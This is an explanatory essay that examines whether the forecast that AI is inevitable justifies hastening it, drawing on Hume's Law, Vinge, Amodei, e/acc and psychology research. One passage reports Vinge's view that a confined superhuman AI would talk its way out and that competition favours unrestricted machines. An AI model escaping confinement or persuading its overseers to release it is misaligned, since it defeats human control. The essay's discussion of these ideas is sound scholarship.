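# Does "it will happen anyway" mean we should hasten it? Technological inevitability and the case for acceleration

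## The argument, and two opposite conclusions from one forecast

Technological inevitability is the idea that some technologies will arrive sooner or later, whatever anyone does to prevent them. Some writers treat this as a reason for action: since the technology is coming anyway, they conclude, people should help it to come sooner. In its plainest form the argument has one premise and one conclusion:

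1. The technology will come whatever we do.
2. Therefore we should bring it sooner.

The best-known recent versions are about artificial intelligence, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for machines that could do most of the mental work people do. But someone could replace AI with human cloning or nuclear weapons in the first line and draw the same conclusion.

Defenders of the premise usually add that if we do not build the technology, someone else will. In May 2015, a few months before he co-founded the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. He added that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His conclusion is about who should build AI, not when, although a new competitor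 in a race may also bring the date forward. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely recalls Altman later remarking that "technology happens because it is possible". Altman was deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb.

Legislators have heard the argument as well. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. According to Leach, industry witnesses inferred that laws to limit the spread of AI were neither possible nor desirable. Those are separate claims, since plenty of desirable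 things are impossible and the reverse. Leach also points out an oddity: the witnesses who described AI as unstoppable also warned that heavy regulation would hold innovation back. They could reply that rules might delay AI, or drive it abroad, without preventing it. That reply is coherent, but it gives up "whatever we do" as far as the date and the place are concerned. (Leach presents representative statements and not counts, so the study is better evidence that people use the argument than of how many do.)

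### Hastening, steering and determinism

Hastening, or accelerating, a technology means making it arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Advocates have used these terms in quite different ways.

In the narrowest sense, hastening a technology means that a company or government finishes its own version sooner, as Altman wanted some group other than Google to do. A wider sense is speeding up one technology, whoever builds it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use this sense in *The future of AI is already written*, where they write of AI that can do entire jobs without human help that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to others. The widest sense is speeding up all technological progress, which is the aim of effective accelerationism (e/acc). According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, this online movement announced itself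 on Twitter in May 2022 and won over investors such as Marc Andreessen.

An argument for one of these is not necessarily an argument for the others. A laboratory can finish its project a year early without the world getting the technology any sooner, if a rival would have finished at that time anyway. A person might want cheap solar power as soon as possible without wanting faster progress in nerve agents.

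That last preference is an example of steering, known technically as differential technological development. Steering means changing which technologies arrive first, by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. It can involve a good deal of hastening, but only of selected technologies. For example, someone who steers might speed up vaccine research while holding back work that makes viruses more infectious, rather than double the funding for both.

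Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human choices hardly alter. The term probably goes back to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who died in 1929. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the strong form, in which technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. Only the first of these claims, that technology follows its own logic, bears on whether anyone can prevent an invention. The same paper credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints, such as physics and energy, that will almost certainly limit future AI systems, but argues that determinists understate how much institutions and interests shape the path. Sociologists who write about the "social shaping" of technology have made the same criticism since the 1980s. They argue that innovation involves many choices between possible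 paths, and that people sometimes make these choices without noticing.

A person can believe that a technology is inevitable without being a determinist. An event is inevitable, as the word is used here, if it will occur sooner or later whatever any realistic actor does. This leaves open when it occurs, how, and with what aims. Someone can think that machines as capable as humans are inevitable in this sense and that nearly everything else about them depends on what people do. An advocate of hastening has to leave at least the date open, because if nothing about the future course of technology could change, advice to hasten it would be as pointless as advice to hold it back.

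Outside technology, people rarely argue that something should happen sooner because it is certain to happen. Everyone now alive will die, but nobody infers a duty to bring a death forward, and much of medicine is devoted to delaying it. People who argue for allowing an earlier death, in the debate over assisted dying, appeal to suffering and the patient's own wishes, and the fact that everyone eventually dies does not settle the matter. An accelerationist will answer that new technology is a benefit and death usually is not. That may be right, but it is an additional claim about value, which the two lines at the head of this section do not include.

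### Vinge's forecast, and what he made of it

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made an influential early version of the forecast about AI, but he did not simply conclude that we should go faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought such minds would drive progress so fast that existing ways of predicting the future would stop working.

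Vinge's claim of inevitability is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He took the "if" seriously, mentioning Roger Penrose's and John Searle's philosophical arguments against thinking machines and a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. On that view, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and progress in hardware might level off before anything "woke up". He returned to the possibility that the Singularity would not happen in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

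Vinge ruled out people choosing not to build the technology once they found it was possible. He argued that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, whether economic, military or even artistic, is so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

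Vinge thought the results could be terrible, so he did not go straight on to recommend speed. He said the human race could become physically extinct, and suggested that this might not be the worst possibility. He also doubted the two safeguards then under discussion. He argued that confining a superhuman mind would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. Building strict rules into it would make it less able than machines without such rules, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

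"And yet ... we are the initiators," he then wrote, and "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", so as to make things happen in ways "less inimical than others". He compared this to starting an avalanche. Small things set off even the largest one, and a person standing at the top can influence how it starts but not whether the snow comes down. He conceded at once that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

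His own candidate was what he called intelligence amplification, meaning tools that raise people's abilities rather than machines that think by themselves. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of a human and a computer, better software for groups, and direct links between nerves and electronics. He had hoped to find clearly safer routes among these, but did not think he had. He was sure of little except that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One reader of his draft had objected that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one shaped by human evolution.

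Vinge still wanted to hasten some things, and he chose them for the kind of arrival of the Singularity they might bring about. He described his amplification projects as another path towards it, and he did not ask anyone to cut funding for AI research.

### What others have concluded

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made much the same pair of claims in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable", but held that people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. In particular, he wanted researchers to speed up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, so that it would mature before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

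Nine months later, Amodei's forecast was, if anything, firmer. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that stopping or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. Yet he also saw room for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny those states advanced chips for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully. So a writer who thinks the event is inevitable can still think that changing its timing by a few years is worth political effort.

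Barnett and his co-authors start from a very similar forecast but reach a different conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. Unlike Amodei, they don't think people can steer the technology, so for them the remaining decision is whether to join in. Both sides have a stake in this. Anthropic builds the technology that Amodei calls inevitable. Barnett and his co-authors published their essay on the website of Mechanize, an automation company, and it ends with an invitation to apply for a job. These interests are a reason to check their premises carefully, but the forecast could still be correct.

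Resignation is another response. At one of the hearings in Leach's study, Senator Richard Blumenthal brought up the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He did not welcome the prospect, and compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Leach pairs this with a remark by Michael Rothschild, who regarded capitalism as a natural phenomenon and thought that being for or against such a thing was "a waste of time and mental energy". If that attitude is right for an inevitable technology, campaigning to speed it up is as much a waste of time as protesting against it.

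Finally, some people resist. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it at first. Signatories could still have thought AI inevitable, since a six-month pause might only delay it. Others reject the forecast. Lovely holds that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI", and Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and his co-authors, argues that societies have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. Lovely and Drago disagree with the accelerationists about the facts, whereas Amodei and Vinge accept the forecast and draw a different lesson from it.

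*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a similar disagreement between whole camps, although every narrative it examines presents AI's course as predetermined. Those most worried about human extinction respond by pushing for centralised control of AI, accelerationists reject regulation, and some academic critics of the industry come to see reform as futile. If three groups can share a premise and recommend such different things, their recommendations must depend heavily on their other beliefs.

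One candidate for that something else is the promise of widely shared prosperity. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives write, finds that they pair this promise with claims of historical inevitability, and argues that the pairing serves to justify present investment. Anyone who believed the promise would have a reason to want the technology soon, even if it were entirely avoidable. Readers who accept only that the technology is inevitable have not yet been given a reason to hasten it.

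The forecast may also affect what it predicts, since an industry, unlike an avalanche, might speed up because people expect it to. Fisher (2025) observes in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing a transformation is inevitable creates competitive pressure to get there first. Altman's email fits this description well. He thought nobody could stop AI, and went on to ask whether he should start a project of his own.

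### Questions to put to the argument

Someone who meets an argument of this kind, about AI or about anything else, can test it by asking the following questions in order.

1. Which moral premise connects "it will happen" with "we should hasten it"? Authors often leave it unstated, and the reader has to supply it before judging whether it is true.
2. What exactly is supposed to be inevitable? It might be the bare event, or also its date, the form the technology takes, or the values that it ends up serving.
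3. How good is the evidence that nobody can stop it or change it?
4. Does anyone's effort alter the outcome? If others would do the same work at nearly the same time, joining in may change very little, and so may staying out.
5. If effort can bring the technology forward, is earlier better, and by how much?
6. Would changing which technologies come first do more good than bringing all of them sooner?
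7. Are there circumstances in which inevitability really does count in favour of speed, and does the case at hand meet them?

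## Find the missing moral premise

The argument for hastening starts with what will happen and ends with what people ought to do. Writing it out in full shows a gap in the middle:

1. Technology X will arrive sooner or later, whatever anyone does.
2. (A moral premise belongs here.)
3. Therefore, we ought to make X arrive sooner.

A sentence that fills the gap is called a bridge premise because it connects a fact to a duty. One example is "We ought to hasten whatever is inevitable." With that sentence in line 2, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the sentence looks false, since it would imply a duty to hasten everyone's death. An advocate of speed needs a better bridge premise.

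### Hume's Law

David Hume made the classic complaint about such gaps in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how anyone could deduce it from statements of a completely different kind, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

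In that passage, Hume asked for an explanation but did not prove that none exists. Later philosophers turned his remark into Hume's Law, the stronger thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion (one about what ought to happen or what is permissible). They have argued about it ever since. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) lists a dozen or more authors on each side, with Elizabeth Anscombe and A. N. Prior on both.

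Prior, a logician from New Zealand, showed in 1960 that the law is false as it stands. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, retells his counterexample as a pair of arguments. One of them has a single premise:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or we ought to shoot all New Zealanders.

This is valid because "A" entails "A or B" for any B at all. The other argument uses the same either-or sentence as a premise:

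- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or we ought to shoot all New Zealanders.
- Therefore, we ought to shoot all New Zealanders.

The law fails whether or not the either-or sentence is a moral one. If it is, then in the shorter argument a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, then in the longer argument a moral conclusion follows from two non-moral premises.

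Prior's trick does not help the argument for hastening. "AI will arrive" entails "either AI will arrive or we ought to hasten it". But to conclude "we ought to hasten it" from that, we would also need the premise that AI will not arrive, which the accelerationist denies.

### Russell's restatement

Russell restated the law so that it survives, first in that paper and then at book length in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). She classifies a sentence by what could change its truth, not by whether it contains the word "ought". She starts with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and marks some of them as "superb", meaning ideal by the moral standards in question. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds are superb, and none of the facts, can turn it from true to false. By this definition,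 "we ought to shoot all New Zealanders" is normative and "tea-drinking is common in England" is not.

Under the restated law, descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees it whichever worlds are superb. To prove this, suppose the premises are true, but some other choice of superb worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises would still be true under that choice, because they are descriptive, so they do not entail the conclusion.

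Neither tea argument is then a problem. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true under any moral standards, so the shorter argument falls under the exception. The longer argument has normative premises, because when tea-drinking is rare, changing which worlds count as superb can make the either-or sentence false.

A critic could object that the theorem doesn't by itself show which arguments are valid, because when the premises are descriptive, the exception applies exactly when the conclusion follows. But the theorem does suggest a good test, which is to keep the facts fixed, vary the moral standards, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

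The argument for hastening fails this test. Suppose a technology will arrive in either 2035 or 2060, depending on what people do. "It will arrive" is true in both worlds, regardless of which is superb. But the technology ought to arrive early if only the 2035 world is superb, and late if only the 2060 world is.

On the strictest reading, "X is inevitable" does entail "X ought to happen", because if X happens in every possible world, it happens in every superb one. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, used an inference of this form to argue that Hume's Law is false, and Russell's exception covers it. But the inference barely helps accelerationists, because everybody fulfils this "duty" whatever they do, including people who campaign against X. It also doesn't follow that X ought to happen early, because X does not happen early in every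 possible world.

### Facts that carry reasons

Pigden warns against reading too much into Hume's Law. Russell proves by the same method that nobody can deduce a substantial claim about the future from claims about the past, yet few people infer from this that there are no facts about the future. So Hume's Law does not support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. It is also compatible with the idea that the ordinary facts of a situation settle what is right, as long as they don't do so by logic alone.

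Moral naturalists, who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, can still reply that some facts are themselves reasons to act. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, that is a reason to wade in, and a bystander who first asked for a further premise would be missing something. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones said "I promise to pay you five dollars," it follows that Jones ought to pay, because taking on an obligation is part of promising.

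For this reply to work, a naturalist would have to show that inevitability by itself gives us a reason to speed things up. Searle's example doesn't transfer, because someone who forecasts rain has not promised to make it rain. Inevitability can matter when combined with other facts. If a river is bound to flood, the town beside it has a reason to build up the banks. But that reason depends on the damage floods do, and it is a reason to prepare. A naturalist who wants a reason to hasten the flood has to point to something besides its certainty.

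### What "ought implies can" yields

One well-known principle does lead from facts about what is possible to a moral conclusion. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that if someone ought to do a thing, they are able to do it. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that, by the same principle, if someone cannot do a thing, it is not true that they ought to do it. Russell accepts this inference, which also falls under her exception, because no choice of superb worlds can include something that happens in no possible world.

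If nobody can prevent X, nobody has a duty to prevent X. This is a good reply to critics who insist that AI companies are obliged to make sure AGI never exists. But having no duty to prevent something doesn't imply a duty to help with it, or even that helping is permissible. A chemist who cannot stop a dictator from obtaining nerve gas has no duty to stop him, but may still be wrong to make it for him.

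The result also applies only to preventing an event. People who can delay an inevitable event could still have a duty to delay it. If democracies can gain a few years, as Amodei thinks, "ought implies can" does not rule out a duty to do so.

Some philosophers also doubt that the principle holds when people have caused their own inability. A man who gambles away the money he owes cannot repay it, but many would say he still ought to. Companies whose own racing had made a technology unstoppable would be in a similar position, and could not so easily excuse themselves by saying that nobody can stop it now.

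### "The outcome will be good"

People who want a technology sooner usually think it will do good, and "we ought to hasten good things" is a reasonable moral premise. It needs some qualification, since a good thing can turn out better if it comes later. But if an advocate of speed adds this premise in line 2, along with the claim that X is good, the conclusion seems to follow without line 1, the claim that X will happen anyway.

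We can test whether an argument for hastening a technology depends on its inevitability by removing that claim and checking whether the conclusion still follows. "X will be good, and we ought to hasten good things, so we ought to hasten X" needs no forecast of inevitability. Barnett and his co-authors make a similar argument when they add to their forecast the claim that the benefits of automating all jobs will far exceed the costs.

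If a technology is inevitable, the case for working on it may be weaker. Suppose two equally good medicines cost the same to develop. One will eventually reach patients whatever anyone does, and the other will never exist unless somebody funds the research now. Funding the first gives patients the medicine a few years sooner, while funding the second gives them a medicine they would otherwise never have. Most people would fund the second, other things being equal.

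### "Nature favours it"

The best-known recent version of the idea that nature favors technology comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc). *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the movement's founders, starts from physics. Drawing on work by the physicist Jeremy England, it says that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this account, life spreads because living things do this well. Intelligence helps organisms find more energy, and markets do the same for whole societies, so the paper counts capitalism as a form of intelligence too. It says one goal of e/acc is to go beyond acknowledging this process and "help its acceleration", which it describes as following the "will of the universe".

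The physics is shaky, because the theorem they rely on compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse, which falls far short of showing a general tendency towards bigger civilisations. Even if they are right about the tendency, going from acknowledging a process to helping it still means going from "is" to "ought". The universe has no will in the sense that a parent or a parliament has one, so there is no instruction to follow. One reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body's nutrients to return to the ecosystem. And if entropy were the goal, people could serve it by burning forests.

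The founders evidently do not want that. In their statement of the movement's aim, civilisations convert free energy into "utility", and the word "entropy" no longer appears. They also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences that lack consciousness, because they expect conscious ones to outcompete them. So they seem to care about consciousness and to rely on natural selection to preserve it. An accelerationist who would change course if physics turned out to favour the zombies already has a moral standard that does not come from physics.

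In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore made a similar criticism of arguments from biology, aimed at Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who had linked better conduct to more evolved conduct. Moore pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those who are fittest to survive. If the earth cooled, he noted, a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlast us, but its survival would not show that it was better.

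Moore also argued more generally that "good" cannot mean the same as any natural property, because we can always sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. This argument is less convincing than it once seemed, because people could also sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists established that it was. But the chemists had evidence, and a philosopher who identifies the good with the highly evolved, or with whatever uses the most energy, needs evidence too.

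Moore was not sure that Spencer relied on evolution, because Spencer also held that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain. In that case pleasure is what matters, and evolution is at most a guide to where people will find it. A sympathetic reader can interpret e/acc in much the same way.

### The most charitable reading of e/acc

On this interpretation the thermodynamics is only background, and the moral premise is that growth is valuable. At some points the founders appear to value growth for itself. They want to spread "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, declare no particular allegiance to biological life, and think it too restrictive to stay "anchored to the human form". Their argument would then run as follows:

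1. It is better in itself for the universe to contain more intelligence and consciousness.
2. Faster technological growth will produce more of both.
3. We ought to do what makes things better, unless we have stronger reasons not to.
4. Therefore, we ought to speed up technological growth, unless we have stronger reasons not to.

This argument is valid, and its first premise is a serious moral position. But someone who accepts that premise may have to welcome a future in which conscious machines replace humans, as long as there are enough machines. People who value intelligence mainly for how it benefits those who have it, or who think humans have a claim to go on existing, will reject the premise or decide that they have stronger opposing reasons.

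Elsewhere the founders value growth for its effects. They write that most free energy lies outside the solar system, so life needs to spread to maintain itself, and that trying to preserve civilisation as it is would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure". They also argue that markets find uses for new technology better than central planners do. To support this, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. The theorem applies to markets only by analogy, because it concerns genetic inheritance in living populations. But these are all claims about consequences, so people can look for evidence for and against them.

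Neither version of the argument depends on inevitability. The founders complain that over-regulation slows progress, so they do not think its pace is fixed. Someone could accept everything they say about the value of growth and still think AGI might never arrive.

### "We should side with what is coming"

Another candidate is that people ought to support whatever is going to win, or be "on the right side of history". Karl Popper attacked this idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His main target was historicism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* defines as the view that laws govern history and that it has a necessary direction and end-point. In chapter 22, Popper criticized the moral theory that he thought went with historicism, especially in Marx. He called it "moral futurism", a version of "might is right" in which future might determines what is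 right. Popper replied that whether to adopt the standards of the future, merely because they are the standards of the future, is itself a moral question, which a forecast cannot answer.

In the summer of 1940, for example, a well-informed European might have thought that a Nazi victory was practically certain. If people ought to side with what is coming, then given the evidence at the time, that person ought to have collaborated.

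Popper also argued that nobody can forecast the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. This is not a strong objection to the forecast that someone will eventually build a certain technology, because people can expect a discovery without knowing what it will consist of. It is a better objection to forecasts of what society will be like afterwards, and anyone who wants to side with the future needs a forecast of that kind to know what they are siding with.

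Marx himself offered a better reason for speed than moral futurism. In the preface to *Capital* he wrote that a society cannot leap over the phases of its development, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". This argument combines a bridge premise, that suffering is bad, with a factual claim, that a quicker transition hurts less. Inevitability matters to the argument because if people could avoid the transition, they could avoid all of its pain. But the factual claim needs evidence in each case, since a rushed transition can hurt more, for instance if workers have less time to find new jobs.

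### Why people miss the gap

Intelligent people may overlook a gap that is obvious on paper partly because an outcome starts to look better to them once it seems likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, at a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each person received one of five versions of the survey, all of which began with a forecast from a group of experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

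Republicans rated both Bush and Gore more highly the more likely each seemed to win, even though most of them did not want Gore. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). People with no party allegiance showed no effect. An election forecast also contains information about what other voters think, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge, and that information might have influenced the ratings instead.

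Their other experiment avoided this problem. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a large or small increase or cut in tuition fees. Students rated a large change as more desirable the likelier it was, even if it was an increase, but probability made no difference to their ratings of a small change. Since the effect appeared only where people had a lot at stake, it could well apply to a technology like AI. However, the students always preferred a cut to an increase. A large increase became more tolerable as it became likelier, but this doesn't show that anyone wanted it sooner.

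*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports two studies in which people viewed restrictions on their freedom more favourably than a control group did when the restrictions were sure to take effect, and less favourably when the same restrictions were described as less than certain. If this carries over to technology, calling a technology inevitable could soften opposition that calling it likely would provoke.

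Kristin Laurin (2018) then looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies of whether approval rises when an expected change becomes real. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers. Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans just before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 in the week afterwards, and the later group had more positive attitudes. She also surveyed smokers in Ontario, 127 two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios and 121 two days after it. All of them had earlier estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers surveyed after the ban lowered their estimates, while those surveyed just before it did not.

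Her largest study followed 621 Americans from December 2016 until just after Donald Trump's inauguration. Once he was in office, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin registered the study's design and analysis in advance, which makes it more convincing than the tiny survey about water bottles. But all three studies concern changes that had only just happened, so they are weaker evidence about attitudes to a technology that may be years away.

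If a future looks slightly more attractive because it seems certain, readers may not notice that an argument for hastening it lacks a moral premise. None of these experiments tested whether readers overlook the missing premise. Such a bias can explain why people accept a bad argument, but it doesn't show that any particular argument is bad.

Replications are scarce. FORRT keeps an online atlas of attempts to repeat published findings. Its *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* page lists 24 studies from that journal, where Kay and colleagues published, but theirs is not among them. Some related findings have failed to replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* page records one replication of a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people defend their social system. Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) ran that replication in Japan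 and found none of the predicted effects.

Kay and colleagues also drew on cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In 2024 a group of laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses what psychologists should and should not conclude from that failure. Neither replication tested whether people come to approve of what seems likely. That effect is plausible, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from a few studies by overlapping groups of researchers.

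## Say what is inevitable: the event, its date, its form or its values

The argument for hastening also needs a clear factual premise. People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims:

- The event: the technology will arrive at some time or other.
- The date: it will arrive by a particular time.
- The form: it will have a particular design, come before or after particular other technologies, and belong to particular people.
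- The values: it will serve particular aims, because its makers build them in or because the institutions around it pursue them.

A person can be right that a technology is coming and wrong about when, as happened with the picture phone. *Technological Inevitability*, an extract from Kevin Kelly's 2010 book, traces the idea to an artist's sketch from 1878, two years after the telephone was patented. The German post office demonstrated working models in 1938. AT&T showed its own at the New York World's Fair in 1964, where Kelly saw it as a boy, and then installed some in public booths. The service never had more than about 500 paying subscribers, and AT&T dropped it ten years later. About 45 years after the fair, Kelly, in California, had a video call with his daughter in Shanghai.

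Visitors to the fair who expected picture phones were right about the event but wrong about the date, since they thought the device would arrive any day. They were also wrong about its form, because Kelly was using a computer and Skype, not a telephone and AT&T, and the call was free.

Even "the event" can mean two things. Kelly distinguishes an invention that exists at least once from one that is widely adopted, with a momentum that the free choices of billions of people cannot divert. Picture phones existed by 1938, but when Kelly wrote, video calls were still unusual even in his own family. He considers inevitability in the first sense trivial, because some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything that can be built. A forecast that an invention will exist at least once therefore doesn't support conclusions about a society where everybody uses it.

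Someone can correctly predict the form a technology will take without knowing what values it will serve. In the mid-1930s Britain and Germany each had a single national broadcaster, and people in both countries listened on similar radio sets. But the BBC had a royal charter that gave it some independence from the government, while Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry ran German radio.

Kelly thinks a great deal stays open. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not," he told an interviewer in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*. He thought the internet was inevitable too, but that people could still decide whether it would be open or closed. He compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where the water certainly runs downhill but nobody can predict the path of a single drop. Barnett and his co-authors use almost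 the same image to argue that people cannot steer technology, so the image is not evidence for either view.

Each added claim also makes a forecast less likely to be true. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a technology will arrive eventually. She thinks that if it arrives, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2040; if it comes by then, a 60% chance that a democracy will build it first; and if that happens too, a 50% chance that it will serve mainly peaceful aims. She should be only about 14% sure that all four claims are true (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5).

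### Certain in the long run

A technology can be certain to arrive without its arrival date being fixed. Let F(t) be the probability that the technology has arrived by time t. Arrival is certain in the long run if F(t) tends to 1 as t grows. This means that for any probability short of 1, such as 99%, there is some date by which the chance of arrival exceeds it. The definition puts no limit on how far away that date is.

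The simplest case uses a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is h, the technology fails to arrive in any one year with probability 1 − h. It fails to arrive in t years running with probability (1 − h)^t, so

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

This tends to 1 for any constant h above zero. The table compares rates of 5% and 10% a year.

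| Years from now | Chance of arrival by then, at 5% a year | Chance of arrival by then, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.997% |

The median wait, by which time the technology is as likely as not to have arrived, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h), or about 14 years at the 5% rate and 7 years at the 10% rate.

These rates could describe the same technology under a cautious policy and an enthusiastic one. The event is inevitable only if F(t) tends to 1 under every policy that someone might realistically adopt. F(t) tends to 1 under both of these policies, but the median wait is twice as long under the cautious one. So policy can affect when an event happens even if the event is inevitable.

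Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, made the same point about Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day will eventually die whether the revolver has six chambers or 600, but can expect to live a hundred times as long with 600. Hellman, a cryptographer writing in the 1980s, thought the superpowers were playing this kind of game. He argued that war would still be inevitable if they halved their nuclear arsenals, and that people had to deal with each of the small risks that added up to it.

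His conclusion depends on the risk not falling fast enough. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, Nye (2022) quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and people reduce it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total chance for all time is only about 5%, so nuclear war would probably never happen even though it could happen in any year.

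The same arithmetic applies to inventions. If a technology's chance of arriving started at 5% a year and fell by a fifth every year, it would have only about a 22% chance of ever arriving. A slower decline can still leave arrival certain. If the chance is 1 in 20 in the first year, 1 in 21 in the second, 1 in 22 in the third and so on, the probability that the technology hasn't arrived after n years is 19/(n + 19), which approaches zero as n grows. If no single year's chance is 100%, eventual arrival is certain exactly when the yearly chances add up to infinity.

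For many technologies, the yearly chance of arrival probably rises because tools get cheaper and knowledge spreads. But it can also fall, for example if investors lose interest or a taboo grows stronger. Someone who claims that a technology will certainly arrive therefore assumes something about how hard people will try to develop it in the distant future.

### Attaching a number of years

In a blog post, *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti objects to claims of inevitability that give no date. He argues that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen in that much time. Even human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. He complains that people use the word to move from claims about the distant future to conclusions about the present. Even if humans will not be the dominant intelligence in a million years,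 it does not follow that we should build superintelligent AI today.

Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. An enthusiast could then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is 10-inevitable. These claims are specific enough to argue about, and Borretti thinks they are false, mainly because only a few very expensive companies can advance the technology.

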